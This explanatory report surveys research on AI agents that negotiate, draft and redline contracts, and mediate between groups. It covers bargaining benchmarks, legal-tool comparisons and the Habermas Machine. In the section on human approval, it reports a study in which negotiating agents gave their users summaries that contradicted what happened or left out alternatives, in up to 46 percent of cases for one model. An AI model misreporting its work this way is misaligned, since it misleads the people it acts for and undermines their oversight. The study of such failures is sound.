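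There is also no single ranking of which model is stronger. When the three companies' top models faced each other, Gemini 3 Pro took 67 percent of the surplus as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller. Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent as a seller, although it had created nearly as much value as the others when bargaining with itself.

Time pressure mattered more than the choice of model. When GPT-5.2 negotiated with GPT-5-mini, switching which one was the seller moved the buyer's share by 17 points, while changing which side was more impatient moved it by about 40. Both agents knew how impatient the other was, which is often not true in real negotiations. Still, someone who urgently needs a deal may lose more by revealing it than by using a cheap model.

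### Equal access to good models

The most direct remedy is to give everyone a good agent. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that justice entitles every citizen to a good enough agent. A government could provide these agents or subsidise private services, though Sharp and colleagues warn that relying on a single provider could weaken competition.

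The supply-contract results only partly support equal access. When a buyer facing a seller with GPT-5.2 upgraded to GPT-5.2 too, the buyer's profit rose from $562 to $607 and the seller lost only $5. But the buyer had earned $655 when both sides used the weaker model. Upgrading both sides raised their combined profit but left the buyer $48 worse off.

People also get different results from the same model. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote the prompts for their agents. Results varied more between these agents than between people who negotiated for themselves. The kind of scaffold that helped some weaker models in PieArena could be a cheaper way to help people than a better model, but wealthy users could buy scaffolds too, and run more agents at once.

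Another proposal is to give agents credentials so that they deal only with others of similar capability. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions this along with baseline services, but suggests that a solution is unlikely to come easily. Credentials would do little for a patient disputing a hospital bill, because the patient can't choose a hospital with an equally weak agent. Qwen3-Max's results also show that bargaining ability would be hard to grade on one scale.

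### Neutral mediators

A mediator could find the terms that a weak agent misses. *Who Should Know What?* describes a trading experiment in which a mediator proposed exchanges that would maximise the total gain, and both agents had to accept. When the mediator knew exactly how much each side valued each good, the results were close to the best possible. Agents bargaining directly over the same goods did better when they knew only the other side's order of preference than when they knew its exact values. They could use those values to demand more, whereas the mediator had no side to favour.

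However, the researchers gave the mediator the true values. A real mediator would have to ask the agents, and a clever agent could exaggerate how much a concession would hurt its principal. A mediator that maximises the total also has no reason to divide it evenly.

Some evidence suggests that models can help people prepare for mediation. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, compared professional mediators with a system that talks to one party at a time. Participants reported similar trust in the mediator and similar confidence that they could reach a good agreement, and the system's estimates of their preferences had 36 percent less error than the mediators' did. More accurate estimates could help someone who has never worked out her own priorities, but the ratings were short-term and the experiment did not involve unequal models. *AI Mediators Regulate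 Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) notes that little research has tested whether model mediators increase joint gains in heated disputes.

### Disclosing the model

There seems to be no experiment in which negotiators learn which model the other side is using. The case for disclosing this is that people in Project Deal couldn't tell from their results that they had the weaker agent. Someone who knew could get a second quote or pay for a better model.

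An agent might make poor use of the same information. The car sellers tested by Cosentino and colleagues did worse when they knew the buyer's priorities. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which used older models such as GPT-4.1, agents ignored differences in bargaining power. Sellers with poor alternatives still opened with extremely high prices, and agents generally conceded more when they had the stronger position. Disclosure would also reveal to the stronger side that it faces an easy opponent. It may therefore be safer to tell the principal than to tell the other agent.

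### Standard protocols

Liang and Xu had models bargain against copies of themselves using only numbers, and the gap between stronger and weaker models did not narrow. The strongest tier achieved 98.3 percent of the best total and the weakest 87.7 percent, a slightly wider gap than when they could talk. Different companies' models also still differed in how they divided the surplus. The weaker models therefore had trouble mostly with the offers themselves rather than with talking.

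Rules about turns can matter far more than which side has the stronger model. In *Who Should Know What?*, two copies of GPT-5.1 bargained over one price, and each was given the other's limit. When the rules allowed one offer and one reply, the seller got 97 percent of the surplus if it made the offer and 0.4 percent if the buyer did. A platform that lets a company make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer could therefore give that company nearly all the surplus, even against an equally good model. With six messages, the seller got 75 percent when it went first and 33 percent when it went second. Longer talks didn't always prevent lopsided splits. Grok 4.7 sellers still got 99 percent when they went first and 17 percent when they didn't.

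### Human approval

Nobody in Project Deal approved a deal before it closed, and Anthropic says people should not deploy agents this way in the real world. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of user approval in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models, with the same model on both sides. In some negotiations, one agent could consult a simulated user, who had to approve the final deal.

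An active user raised that side's payout by an average of 13.7 percent. A passive user who always gave replies such as "I'll leave it to you" made no difference, so approval helps only if the person engages with the decision. Consulting an active user once, at the start, produced about half the gain. The benefit was greatest when the two sides were dividing a sum of money or agreeing on one price. In two games where they divided several kinds of items and could gain by trading, the user made no significant difference. This suggests that users mainly helped their agents get a larger share.

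Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19.0 percent from having a user, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7 percent, so user approval might narrow the gap between models. But GPT-5.6 Terra played the user, so Haiku may have benefited from a more capable model's advice, and a busy person might not help it as much.

The agents also misinformed their users. In 13 percent of negotiations with an active user, the agent's report contradicted what had happened or left out an important alternative. The rate was 46 percent for Haiku, 15 percent for Sonnet 5 and 1 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. People with weaker models may therefore have the most need to check their agent's work and the least reliable information for doing so. The software could help by showing the user the actual offer next to the agent's summary.

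### A large firm and a consumer

A consumer only occasionally buys a laptop or disputes a bill, but a large firm has the same negotiation thousands of times. The firm can test its agent on past cases, knows what other customers accepted, and often sets the rules of the conversation. Few people would complain about losing $2.45 on a purchase, even if they noticed, but over a million sales the firm would gain $2.45 million. Sharp and colleagues argue that existing law is poorly suited to this kind of harm, because there may be no single, clearly defined wrong. They suggest tracking how far free agents fall behind premium ones. A regulator could go further by sending agents of different quality to the same firm and comparing the prices they get.

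Clear instructions about complaint procedures and consumer rights could be an easy way to improve a consumer's agent, and may matter more than a better model. In some of the disputes that Liu simulated, an institution called its offer final and claimed that there was nobody to appeal to. The consumer could always appeal, but the agents tried this in only 56 percent of these cases, while a simple rule-based program tried it every time.

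Competition also protects consumers. If five shops sell the same laptop, even a weak agent can compare prices and walk away. A tenant who wants her deposit back has only one landlord to deal with, so her agent's skill and her legal rights matter much more.

### A rich state and a poor one

The evidence about states is much thinner. The simplified trade talks in *TradeWar* aren't intended as a basis for policy recommendations. Results from supply contracts are a poor substitute, since trade talks can involve hundreds of issues and the states may depend on each other for security or aid.

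The gap between states could be partly deliberate. Sharp and colleagues point out that governments already restrict exports of advanced chips, and could keep the best agents at home and export versions that plan less well. A poor state that rents its model from a company in the rich state would also have to trust that company with its reservation value, and could lose access during a dispute. The poor state could avoid both risks by running an open-weight model itself, but it would need computing power and engineers.

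A country with a few trade lawyers might gain more from an ordinary model than a country with hundreds would from an excellent one. The model could read every annex and find exchanges that a small team would miss. But it could not give the country another market for its exports, so the country's best alternative to a deal (its BATNA) would be as weak as before. If the country's AI agent ignored that weakness, as the models in *LLM Rationalis?* did, it might hold out too long and lose a deal the country needs.

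## Drafting and negotiating contract text

After agents agree on a price, a quantity and a date, someone must turn those terms into a contract. The text has to cover problems such as a late payment or a broken-down truck, and a judge who knows nothing about the negotiation must be able to apply it. Companies now give part of this work to language models, which draft well but are weaker at deciding which terms to contest.

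### Drafting "delivery in 30 days"

Suppose that a bakery agrees by email to buy an oven for $20,000, with a deposit up front and "delivery in 30 days". Both sides think they have settled the delivery, but the phrase leaves a good deal open:

- Do the 30 days run from the email, the signing of the contract or the payment of the deposit?
- Does delivery mean that the oven has left the factory, reached the bakery's door, or started working in its kitchen?
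- Who bears the loss if the oven is destroyed on the way?
- What does the bakery get if the oven is late, and when may it give up and buy another?
- What happens if the kitchen isn't ready, or a port strike holds up the oven?

Some of these questions have a legal default when the parties don't answer them, though not always the one they would expect. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the basis of sales law in nearly every American state, the default place of delivery is the seller's place of business, so the bakery might have to pick up the oven from the seller.

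If earlier clauses define the Oven, the Premises and the Price, a fuller version could read:

> 4.1 The Seller shall deliver the Oven to the Premises and install it there in working order within 30 days after the Deposit Date (the "Deadline").
>
> 4.2 "Deposit Date" means the day on which the Seller receives the full deposit under clause 3.2.
>
> 4.3 For each full day of delay after the Deadline, the Price falls by $100, up to a total of $2,000.
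>
> 4.4 If the Seller has not complied with clause 4.1 within 20 days after the Deadline, the Buyer may cancel this Agreement by written notice, and the Seller shall refund all payments within 10 days after that notice.
>
> 4.5 The Deadline extends by one day for each day on which (a) the Buyer does not give the Seller access to the Premises, or (b) an event that the Seller could not reasonably have prevented makes delivery impossible. Part (b) applies only if the Seller tells the Buyer about the event within three days after learning of it.
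>
> 4.6 The Seller bears the risk of loss of or damage to the Oven until it has complied with clause 4.1.

The definition in clause 4.2 sets the day the 30 days start and makes payment of the deposit a condition of the seller's duty to deliver. Clauses 4.3 and 4.4 provide remedies. Cross-references connect these clauses, and they break easily. If someone inserts a new clause before 3.2 and forgets to update the cross-reference, the deadline may never start to run.

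Most of this was not in the emails, so the drafter is still negotiating. Whoever writes the first version chooses the $100 late fee, and a bakery that loses $400 in sales a day may want more. But American courts can refuse to enforce a very high fee if it works as a penalty.

The longer clause still has gaps. If a strike lasts six months, clause 4.5 keeps moving the deadline, and the bakery never gets its right to cancel under clause 4.4. A 60-day limit on extensions under part (b) would fix that. The clause also doesn't settle whether the $100 a day replaces the bakery's right to claim for lost sales.

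### Events nobody discussed

No draft covers everything, so a court may have to supply a term the parties left out. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested how well readers can infer such a term from the rest of the contract. They took real signed contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, and described an event that would trigger it. Ordinary people predicted the hidden term about half the time, twice the chance rate. Practising lawyers were right 59 percent of the time, and language models 88 percent.

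The models succeeded largely by relying on what such deals usually contain. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that this explains about two thirds of the models' success, and the wording of the particular contract explains the rest. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60 percent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Drafters should therefore take the most care to write out unusual terms. If the bakery bargained hard for a right to cancel after five days, it can't rely on a reader to infer that right from the other clauses.

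### How a drafting tool works

A drafting tool usually retrieves a template or a precedent (an earlier contract of the same kind), and a language model fits the agreed terms into it. When the other side sends its own text, the tool compares it with the company's playbook, a written list of preferred, acceptable and unacceptable terms. The bakery's playbook might list a late fee of $100 a day as preferred, $50 as acceptable, and any contract without a right to cancel as unacceptable.

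*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a method of comparing a contract with a template, which splits the template into its key concepts and asks a model whether the contract implies each of them. The tool can then repeat the test in reverse to find anything in the contract that the template lacks. If the seller adds that the price reduction is the buyer's only remedy for delay, every concept in the bakery's template may still be present, and only the reverse test would find the addition.

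The tool then proposes a redline, a marked-up version of the contract that shows one side's changes. It briefly explains each change and passes the result to a lawyer. For example, if the seller has cut the late fee to $25, the redline might restore $100, with a note that the lawyer may go down to $50.

These tools grew out of research on finding and classifying clauses. *CUAD* (2021) provided 510 contracts with 13,101 labelled clauses for training models to pick out terms that a lawyer should check. In ContractNLI, a dataset that *CEBench* (2024) describes, a model must decide whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a given statement, and identify the words that prove it. Neither dataset tests whether a model can write a good clause or decide when to insist on one.

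### Where errors enter

Software that compares meanings can miss a small change in a number. The contract revision system in *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) has trouble with increased budgets and moved milestone dates, though it reliably sends vendor-specific changes to a lawyer. A tool with this weakness might treat "within 50 days" as equivalent to "within 30 days". Software that highlights every changed character would catch this, so it makes sense to use both.

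Edits can also break definitions and references. If a redline changes "Deposit Date" to "Payment Date" in clause 4.1 but not in 4.2, the 30 days no longer have a defined start. *ContractScrub* tests whether models can find such mistakes in the final check before signing. According to *Thomson* (2026), which uses the benchmark, it has 3,014 items in 44 contracts. Half of the items are defined terms for the model to find, and the rest are errors, including 689 capitalised terms that the contract never defines and 130 references to the wrong party. Only one leading model found more than 60 percent of the items, averaged over the categories.

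Models can also miss errors hidden on purpose. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2026) altered real contracts in ten ways to produce more than 7,500 flawed versions. The models it tested often overlooked the subtler flaws and had even more trouble explaining why a flaw mattered legally.

Changes that subtly favour the other side may do the most harm if missed. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) presents a model for Japanese law and a review test based on Japanese government model contracts and their commentary. The model was weakest on clauses that had been tilted against the client. Claude Opus covered 47.5 percent of the points on the review checklists, and the open models covered 17 to 27 percent. The researchers also trained their model on 322 sound clauses in which they had planted 26 kinds of one-sided term. Learning to spot these terms did not carry over to the checklists, which stress consequences for a start-up,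 such as what happens when someone buys the company. A tool may therefore learn to flag unlimited liability in any contract and still miss how a clause would affect a particular client.

Finding a bad clause and repairing it are also separate skills. In *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts*, Wardas (2026) found that models' relative performance can differ sharply between such tasks, and recommended choosing a model for each task.

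### Tools compared with lawyers

In February 2025, the legal-technology evaluator Vals AI published an early comparison of lawyers and AI tools on redlining. Law firms supplied 20 questions, and Vals AI used a language model to score the answers against 69 checks. Independent lawyers, who did not know they were part of a study, passed 79.7 percent of the checks, compared with 53.6 percent for vLex's Vincent AI. For Harvey Assistant, the report's text gives 59.4 percent, but its results table gives 65.0. The lower figure is probably right, since it equals 41 of 69 checks, and no whole number of checks comes to 65.0 percent.

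In one question, the only change to a licence agreement was a new clause on page 11. The lawyers found it easily. Vincent failed to distinguish old text from new, and Harvey found the clause but also flagged many changes that nobody had made. The test may understate both products' abilities, because Vals AI used their general assistants instead of their dedicated redlining features. On the other hand, vendors could withdraw their results before publication, and at least one participant was a Vals AI customer. The company's second report, from October 2025, covered legal research, not drafting.

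AI tools did much better at writing first drafts. In a LegalBenchmarks.ai study reported by LawNext (2025), Anna Guo and four colleagues gave 30 drafting tasks from practising lawyers to 13 AI tools and to in-house commercial lawyers with ten years' experience on average. They used automated scoring and expert reviewers to judge whether each draft was accurate and legally adequate. The lawyers' drafts passed 56.7 percent of the time and the tools' drafts 57 percent on average. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3 percent and the best lawyer 70 percent, a difference of one draft out of 30.

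The lawyers and the tools had different strengths, which the averages don't show. In tasks with high legal risk, specialised legal tools gave an explicit warning in 83 percent of drafts and general models in 55 percent, while the lawyers gave none. One of the risks was a penalty clause that might be unenforceable in New York, the same problem an excessive late fee would cause in the oven contract. One lawyer also wrote 9 percent where the instructions called for 10, a mistake no tool made. But when a task required combining a template, a term sheet, emails and a screenshot, only the lawyer got the company's details right. Lawyers were also better at avoiding needless concessions. The lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task, while the tools took seconds.

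#### Redlining over several rounds

RedlineBench, which the AI-based law firm Crosby and the data company micro1 released in June 2026, tests how models respond to the other side in a contract negotiation, which writing a first draft doesn't require. Lawyers played out three software deals between a small company selling an AI product and larger customers, with four turns per negotiation. At each turn they marked up the contract and wrote criteria for a good markup. A model received the same contract, its own side's playbook and a description of the deal, and returned its own markup. Three language models judged that markup against the lawyers' criteria by majority vote.

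| Who marked up the contract | Overall score (%) | First-turn score (%) | Edits per task | Characters per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | not scored | not scored | 29.5 | 101 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5 | 30.3 | 27.0 | 510 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.3 | 22.6 | 21.6 | 318 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1 | 21.9 | 15.1 | 518 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.4 | 17.9 | 10.8 | 464 |

The models did worst on the first turn, when they had to decide what to change in a clean template. The lawyers agreed most about what mattered on this turn, so differences of taste between them can't fully explain the low scores. When the other side made changes, the models accepted far too many of them. They met 80 to 99 percent of the criteria that called for accepting a change, but only 6 to 50 percent of those that called for rejecting one. All four models also scored 4 to 8 points lower when they represented the small company,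 which had less bargaining power and needed good advice more.

The criteria came from the lawyers' own markups, and a second lawyer working alone might also miss many of them, so GPT-5.5's score of 50.5 percent does not mean it is half as good as a lawyer. Crosby also has a stake in the result because it sells contract work that combines AI with human lawyers. Claude Fable 5's figures come from a single run, while those for each of the other models come from three. Newer models have since appeared.

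*The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026), by the contract software vendor LegalOn, concluded from 3,282 head-to-head reviews that general-purpose AI gets the most important provisions wrong. In a test by Ivo, another vendor, its own product beat Claude. According to BriefGlance's *Legal AI Showdown*, Ivo took under three minutes per contract, while a lawyer took about ten hours to review all 19. Specialised tools may well be better at review, but in the LegalBenchmarks.ai study they did not meaningfully outperform general models at drafting. Vendors' own tests do little to remedy the lack of information on the performance and risks of widely marketed legal tools, which Guha, Zhang and colleagues note in *There is no free benchmark*.

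### Lawyers working with the tools

Most lawyers who use these tools edit the output, so comparing people with and without AI is closer to practice. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, first released as a working paper in 2025. Each of 127 law students completed six assignments, two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with vLex's Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers. The graders did not know which students had used AI. Two law firms and the universities of Minnesota and Michigan paid for the study, and OpenAI and vLex provided free access to their products.

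Both tools improved the quality of the work on four of the six assignments and saved time on five. The confidentiality agreement, the only contract in the trial, was not among the four that improved in quality (LawNext, 2025). The gains were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, much of which a standard form already supplies for a routine contract. Invented material appeared 11 times in work done with o1-preview and three times in work done with Vincent.

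Both tools are now old. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that in a 2026 trial with about 100 students, newer tools raised overall performance by nearly 60 percent without weakening the students' grasp of the law. That trial was about legal reasoning, so controlled trials have still tested contract work on only one confidentiality agreement.

### Two systems and one confidentiality agreement

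On 7 November 2023, the British company Luminance (2023) announced what it called the first negotiation of a contract entirely by AI. The BBC's *Can AI cut humans out of contract negotiations?* describes the demonstration, which Luminance invited reporters to watch at its London office. Two laptops ran the company's Autopilot software, one representing Luminance's general counsel, Harry Borovick, and the other Connagh McCormick, general counsel of Prosapient, a Luminance customer. A screen on the wall listed every change to the contract.

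The Law Gazette reports that both companies had entered their requirements beforehand. Autopilot opened the agreement in Microsoft Word and rewrote terms that fell outside those requirements, for example changing a six-year term to three years. The software on the other laptop accepted or countered each change. After several rounds over a few minutes, the software sent the agreed version to both lawyers to check and sign.

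The demonstration showed that software could handle the whole process, from incoming draft to signature page. It was a weak test of negotiation because confidentiality agreements are short and standardised, both sides wanted to sign, and both used the same product.

In deployments since then, people have stayed closely involved in the final steps before signing. Sacra's *Luminance Automates Contract Negotiation* estimates that Luminance had 700 customers in 70 countries and $30 million in annual recurring revenue in 2024. Those figures cover all its products, so they don't measure how many agreements Autopilot has settled. Crosby's customers send it a contract through Slack, and its software and in-house lawyers review it together for a fixed fee. Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026) reports that the firm has raised over $85 million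 and wants to cut the time to signature from weeks to hours. It adds that most traditional law firms still make little use of agents.

### When both sides use the same model

Two lawyers reading a contract for opposite sides check each other's work, because one may notice what the other missed. This protection weakens if both rely on the same model. Suppose that each side's tool misses a given drafting error with probability m, and that ρ is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is

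m² + ρm(1 − m).

If each tool misses an error 40 percent of the time (m = 0.4), roughly the miss rate of a good model on ContractScrub, two independent tools would both miss it 16 percent of the time. They would both miss it 28 percent of the time if their misses had a correlation of 0.5, and 40 percent of the time if they always failed together.

Checking a draft with a model from a different vendor may help less than expected. Arbel and Hoffman found that errors were strongly correlated across models, and they warn that a panel of models provides replication more than independent verification. A human reader, or a simple program that checks every definition and cross-reference, is more likely to make different errors from the model that wrote the draft.

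The parties bear the consequences of a shared mistake. If both tools overlook the six-month strike, the bakery can't cancel the contract, even though neither side intended that. It might have a claim against its lawyer, who remains responsible for checking the work, but software vendors commonly limit their liability in their terms of sale. A shared error can also benefit one side, which then has little reason to point it out.

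A shared vendor also creates a conflict of interest. Autopilot draws on each company's past agreements and preferred positions, so the vendor may hold both sides' fallback terms. Customers need assurance that the vendor keeps each side's terms separate, and that its suggested "standard" wording doesn't routinely favour suppliers over buyers. RedlineBench found that models readily accept changes, which would make the problem worse. If both sides' agents tend to accept whatever they receive, the side that sends its changes first may get most of what it wants.

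### Clearer contracts or longer ones

Software makes it easy to add text, and some evidence suggests that models do. Multiplying the number of edits in RedlineBench by their average length gives about 3,000 characters of changes per task for the lawyers, 5,000 for Claude Opus 4.8 and nearly 14,000 for GPT-5.5. The lawyers changed a few words at a time, while the models tended to replace whole passages. Some of the new text replaced existing text, so the contracts did not necessarily grow by as much. But the other side has to read all of the new text, and each rewritten paragraph could make a defined term inconsistent with the rest of the contract.

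Language models could also make contracts more complete without making them longer. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that parties name a model in a "Choice of Model" clause, and that courts consult it about anything the contract leaves out. Before signing, both sides could run the draft through that model to see how it would fill each gap. The bakery and the seller might ask about a six-month strike. They can leave the contract as it is if they both like the answer, or add a sentence if they don't.

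This would leave fewer accidental gaps, but parties leave some gaps on purpose. The seller might dislike the model's prediction and say nothing, because raising the subject could lose it the sale. A court would then have to decide whether the seller had accepted the prediction by signing. Arbel and Hoffman concede that some courts may not enforce such clauses, and the model may no longer be available by the time a dispute arises. They propose that a clause naming a model without a version should cover its successors, so the prediction the parties liked at signing could change before they need it.

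## Drafting texts between states and groups

A court can fill gaps in a private contract, but a state usually has to consent before an international court can hear a case against it, so the drafters of a treaty have to settle more in the text. Each government must also be able to defend that text at home. Language models can do much of the clerical work involved, and in experiments with citizens they have written statements that people on both sides of an issue endorsed. There is much less evidence about how well they serve states.

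### How diplomats arrive at one text

Delegations put square brackets around wording they have not agreed on. A draft treaty on river pollution might read:

> Each Party [shall] [should] cut its discharges of mercury by [30] [50] per cent by 2035.

The first choice determines whether the promise is binding, and the second determines how much it requires. A delegation that concedes one often wants a concession elsewhere in return, as in the trade between salary and start date in the job offer. A single word can determine whether a state joins. The final draft at the 2015 Paris climate talks said that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emission targets. The United States could not accept that as a legal duty, and the secretariat changed the word to "should" as a technical correction.

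When the number of bracketed, or disputed, passages grows, a chair may set aside the delegations' drafts and write a single text. American mediators did this at Camp David in 1978. They showed Egypt and Israel a draft, asked each what was wrong with it, and revised it about 23 times in 13 days. Each side only had to criticise the draft, which is easier than making a concession, and didn't have to accept anything until the end.

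Drafters leave some wording vague on purpose. Security Council Resolution 242, adopted unanimously in 1967, calls for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Because the English has no "the" before "territories", Israel could read it as meaning only some of them. The French version, "des territoires occupés", can mean all of them. States have argued about the phrase ever since, but if a drafting tool had clarified the English, the Council might not have reached agreement.

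The French wording matters because both versions are official. Treaties made at the United Nations normally have six equally authentic texts, in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a reader presumes that the terms have the same meaning in each text. If a difference remains after the usual rules of interpretation, the reader looks for the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's purpose.

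A model can help at every step, but it has no authority to settle any of them.

| Step | What a model can do | What needs political authority |
|---|---|---|
| Bracketed text | List open points, track who proposed what, suggest trades | Giving up a position |
| Chair's draft | Write alternative wordings and predict objections | Choosing a draft and accepting it |
| Ambiguous wording | Flag phrases that the parties may read differently | Deciding whether to leave them vague |
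| Official languages | Compare the versions and find differences | Approving each version |

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, the best-tested drafter of shared statements, works much like a negotiation chair who drafts a single text, although its users are citizens. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will come to agree if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions.

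A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words. One language model reads all the opinions and writes candidate statements for the group. A second model, the reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates. The system then uses these rankings to simulate an election.

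Write d(A, B) for the number of people who are predicted to prefer statement A to statement B. Statement A wins if

d(A, B) > d(B, A) for every other statement B.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Schulze method, the voting rule used here, then compares chains of victories and ranks each chain by its weakest victory.

Suppose five neighbours disagree about closing their street to cars. The options are closing it (A), closing it only at weekends (B) and keeping it open (C). Two people would rank them A, B, C, two would choose C, B, A, and one would choose B, A, C. Only one person puts B first, but B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so B wins. The rule also prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting its vote, which is useful when a model writes many similar drafts.

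According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), four separate simulated elections, each with 16 candidates, supply the four statements that participants see. The participants rank these themselves, then criticize the winner in writing. The machine uses their criticism to write new statements, which they also rank. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

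#### What the experiments found

The study included 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the mediator's 44 percent. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and participants liked longer statements, but they still endorsed the machine's more strongly after a correction for length. Because the mediators were amateurs and the test had no round of criticism, the result provides little evidence of how the machine would compare with an experienced envoy.

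The discussions also brought participants' views closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points and unanimity scores 100. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, and in the first of three large samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not rise among people who only read and rated each other's opinions. However, views also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may be due more to the procedure than to the model.

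Criticism improved the statements. In the three samples, 64 to 68 percent of participants preferred the revised version, and a further experiment confirmed that the machine's use of the criticism made a difference. Revision also gave minority opinions more weight. People in the minority made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and according to an analysis of the wording, their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones.

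A second trial recruited 200 people representative of the British population in age, ethnicity and other respects. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, while views on Brexit did not change. Unlike members of a full citizens' assembly, the participants heard no expert witnesses, and the machine doesn't check facts.

States would need a different voting rule from neighbours, who can be outvoted, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that designers can replace the rule without changing the rest of the system. Designers tried several rules in an earlier version, including one that considered only the most dissatisfied participant, which is closer to how a chair has to think about a possible veto. But diplomats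 would soon notice that rules that compare how strongly people feel can reward a participant who exaggerates.

### Later tests and criticism

Later studies have tested parts of this design. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) rebuilt the machine with a small general model, Gemma 2 9B, and varied the number of candidates from 1 to 50. More candidates brought no clear improvement. On a measure where lower is better, the score was 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with 50, and a simpler method that picks the best of several drafts did better throughout. However, a language model computed these scores, and the study did not ask participants for their views. The original system used models trained on people's own ratings and rankings, and Tessler and colleagues found that its simulated election contributed most to endorsement, so the election may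 help little when the predicted votes are poor.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied live discussions among 879 people, who worked in groups of three to divide a donation budget among charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake. Each group had five minutes to talk per round. In the larger of two studies, a model joined some rounds, either to summarise the discussion or to correct problems such as premature agreement. Groups with a model agreed no more than groups without one, but participants preferred having it and most often said it made the discussion more inclusive. But the transcripts showed that people's shares of the conversation were as unequal with a model as without one.

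The facilitator also shifted some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points, although overall agreement didn't change. A mediator between states would lose its post if a party discovered that much influence. The parties might not discover it, because people reported more trust in the process under the same conditions.

In a letter to *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may have trusted the Habermas Machine because it seemed objective, without understanding its designers' choices about ranking and training, according to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a criticism by Volpe, who draws on Habermas's own theory to argue that optimising for consensus may conflict with genuine deliberation. Volpe notes that Habermas did not say deliberation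 should be organised around reaching consensus.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, accepts that people rank the machine's statements highly but questions what the rankings prove. The machine may have found wording that everyone can tolerate without anyone having considered the other side's reasons. Flechtner proposes to test this with the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people who share reasons also share conclusions. For each pair of participants i and j, it compares how similar their views on the arguments are, ρ(C_i, C_j), with how similarly they rank the policies, ρ(P_i, P_j):

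DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |ρ(C_i, C_j) − ρ(P_i, P_j)|.

If two people's views on the arguments correlate at 0.6 and their policy rankings correlate at 0.5, the pair scores 0.8 on the index. Two people who disagree about both can score just as well, because the score depends on how consistent the two correlations are with each other, not on how much the two people agree.

This is a strong objection to calling the machine's output deliberation, but a weaker one to using the machine for diplomacy, where the best available result may be wording that each side accepts for its own reasons. Such wording can lead to long disputes over its meaning, as it did with Resolution 242.

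In Flechtner's own experiments, groups of five models held 1,320 discussions of topics from real citizens' assemblies. On a standard measure of courtesy and justification, they scored 2.94 out of 4, compared with 2.98 for people. But their opinions at the start were about a third as diverse as people's, and discussion raised their index by 0.03, compared with 0.10 for the human assemblies. In a small pilot, agents with profiles drawn from real participants' answers started out further apart than people do, but discussion still did not raise their index. A negotiation rehearsed entirely with models may therefore reach agreement too easily to show where real delegations will get stuck.

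### Joint statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest use of these methods in a real conflict. Between April and July 2024, the team worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups. More than 100 peacebuilders took part, in three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each group first held its own discussion online, and then all three held a joint one.

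Participants wrote short answers to a question and voted on each other's. A program estimated the votes that people had not cast and looked for answers with support on every side. One of its measures was the lowest level of agreement in any group G:

a_min(s) = min a(s, G),

where a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s. A statement with 98, 97 and 70 percent support scores 70, and one with 84, 85 and 86 percent scores 84. The second ranks higher although its average is lower, and a large group can't outvote a small one. This suits talks between states better than a majority vote does.

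Models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series then merged the best answers into a few clear statements, with instructions to keep the participants' own words. Native speakers checked the result, and representatives of all sides reviewed it. In the final vote, the participants voted on every statement, without software estimates. Five demands to world leaders each won at least 90 percent agreement on every side. All sides ranked "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first.

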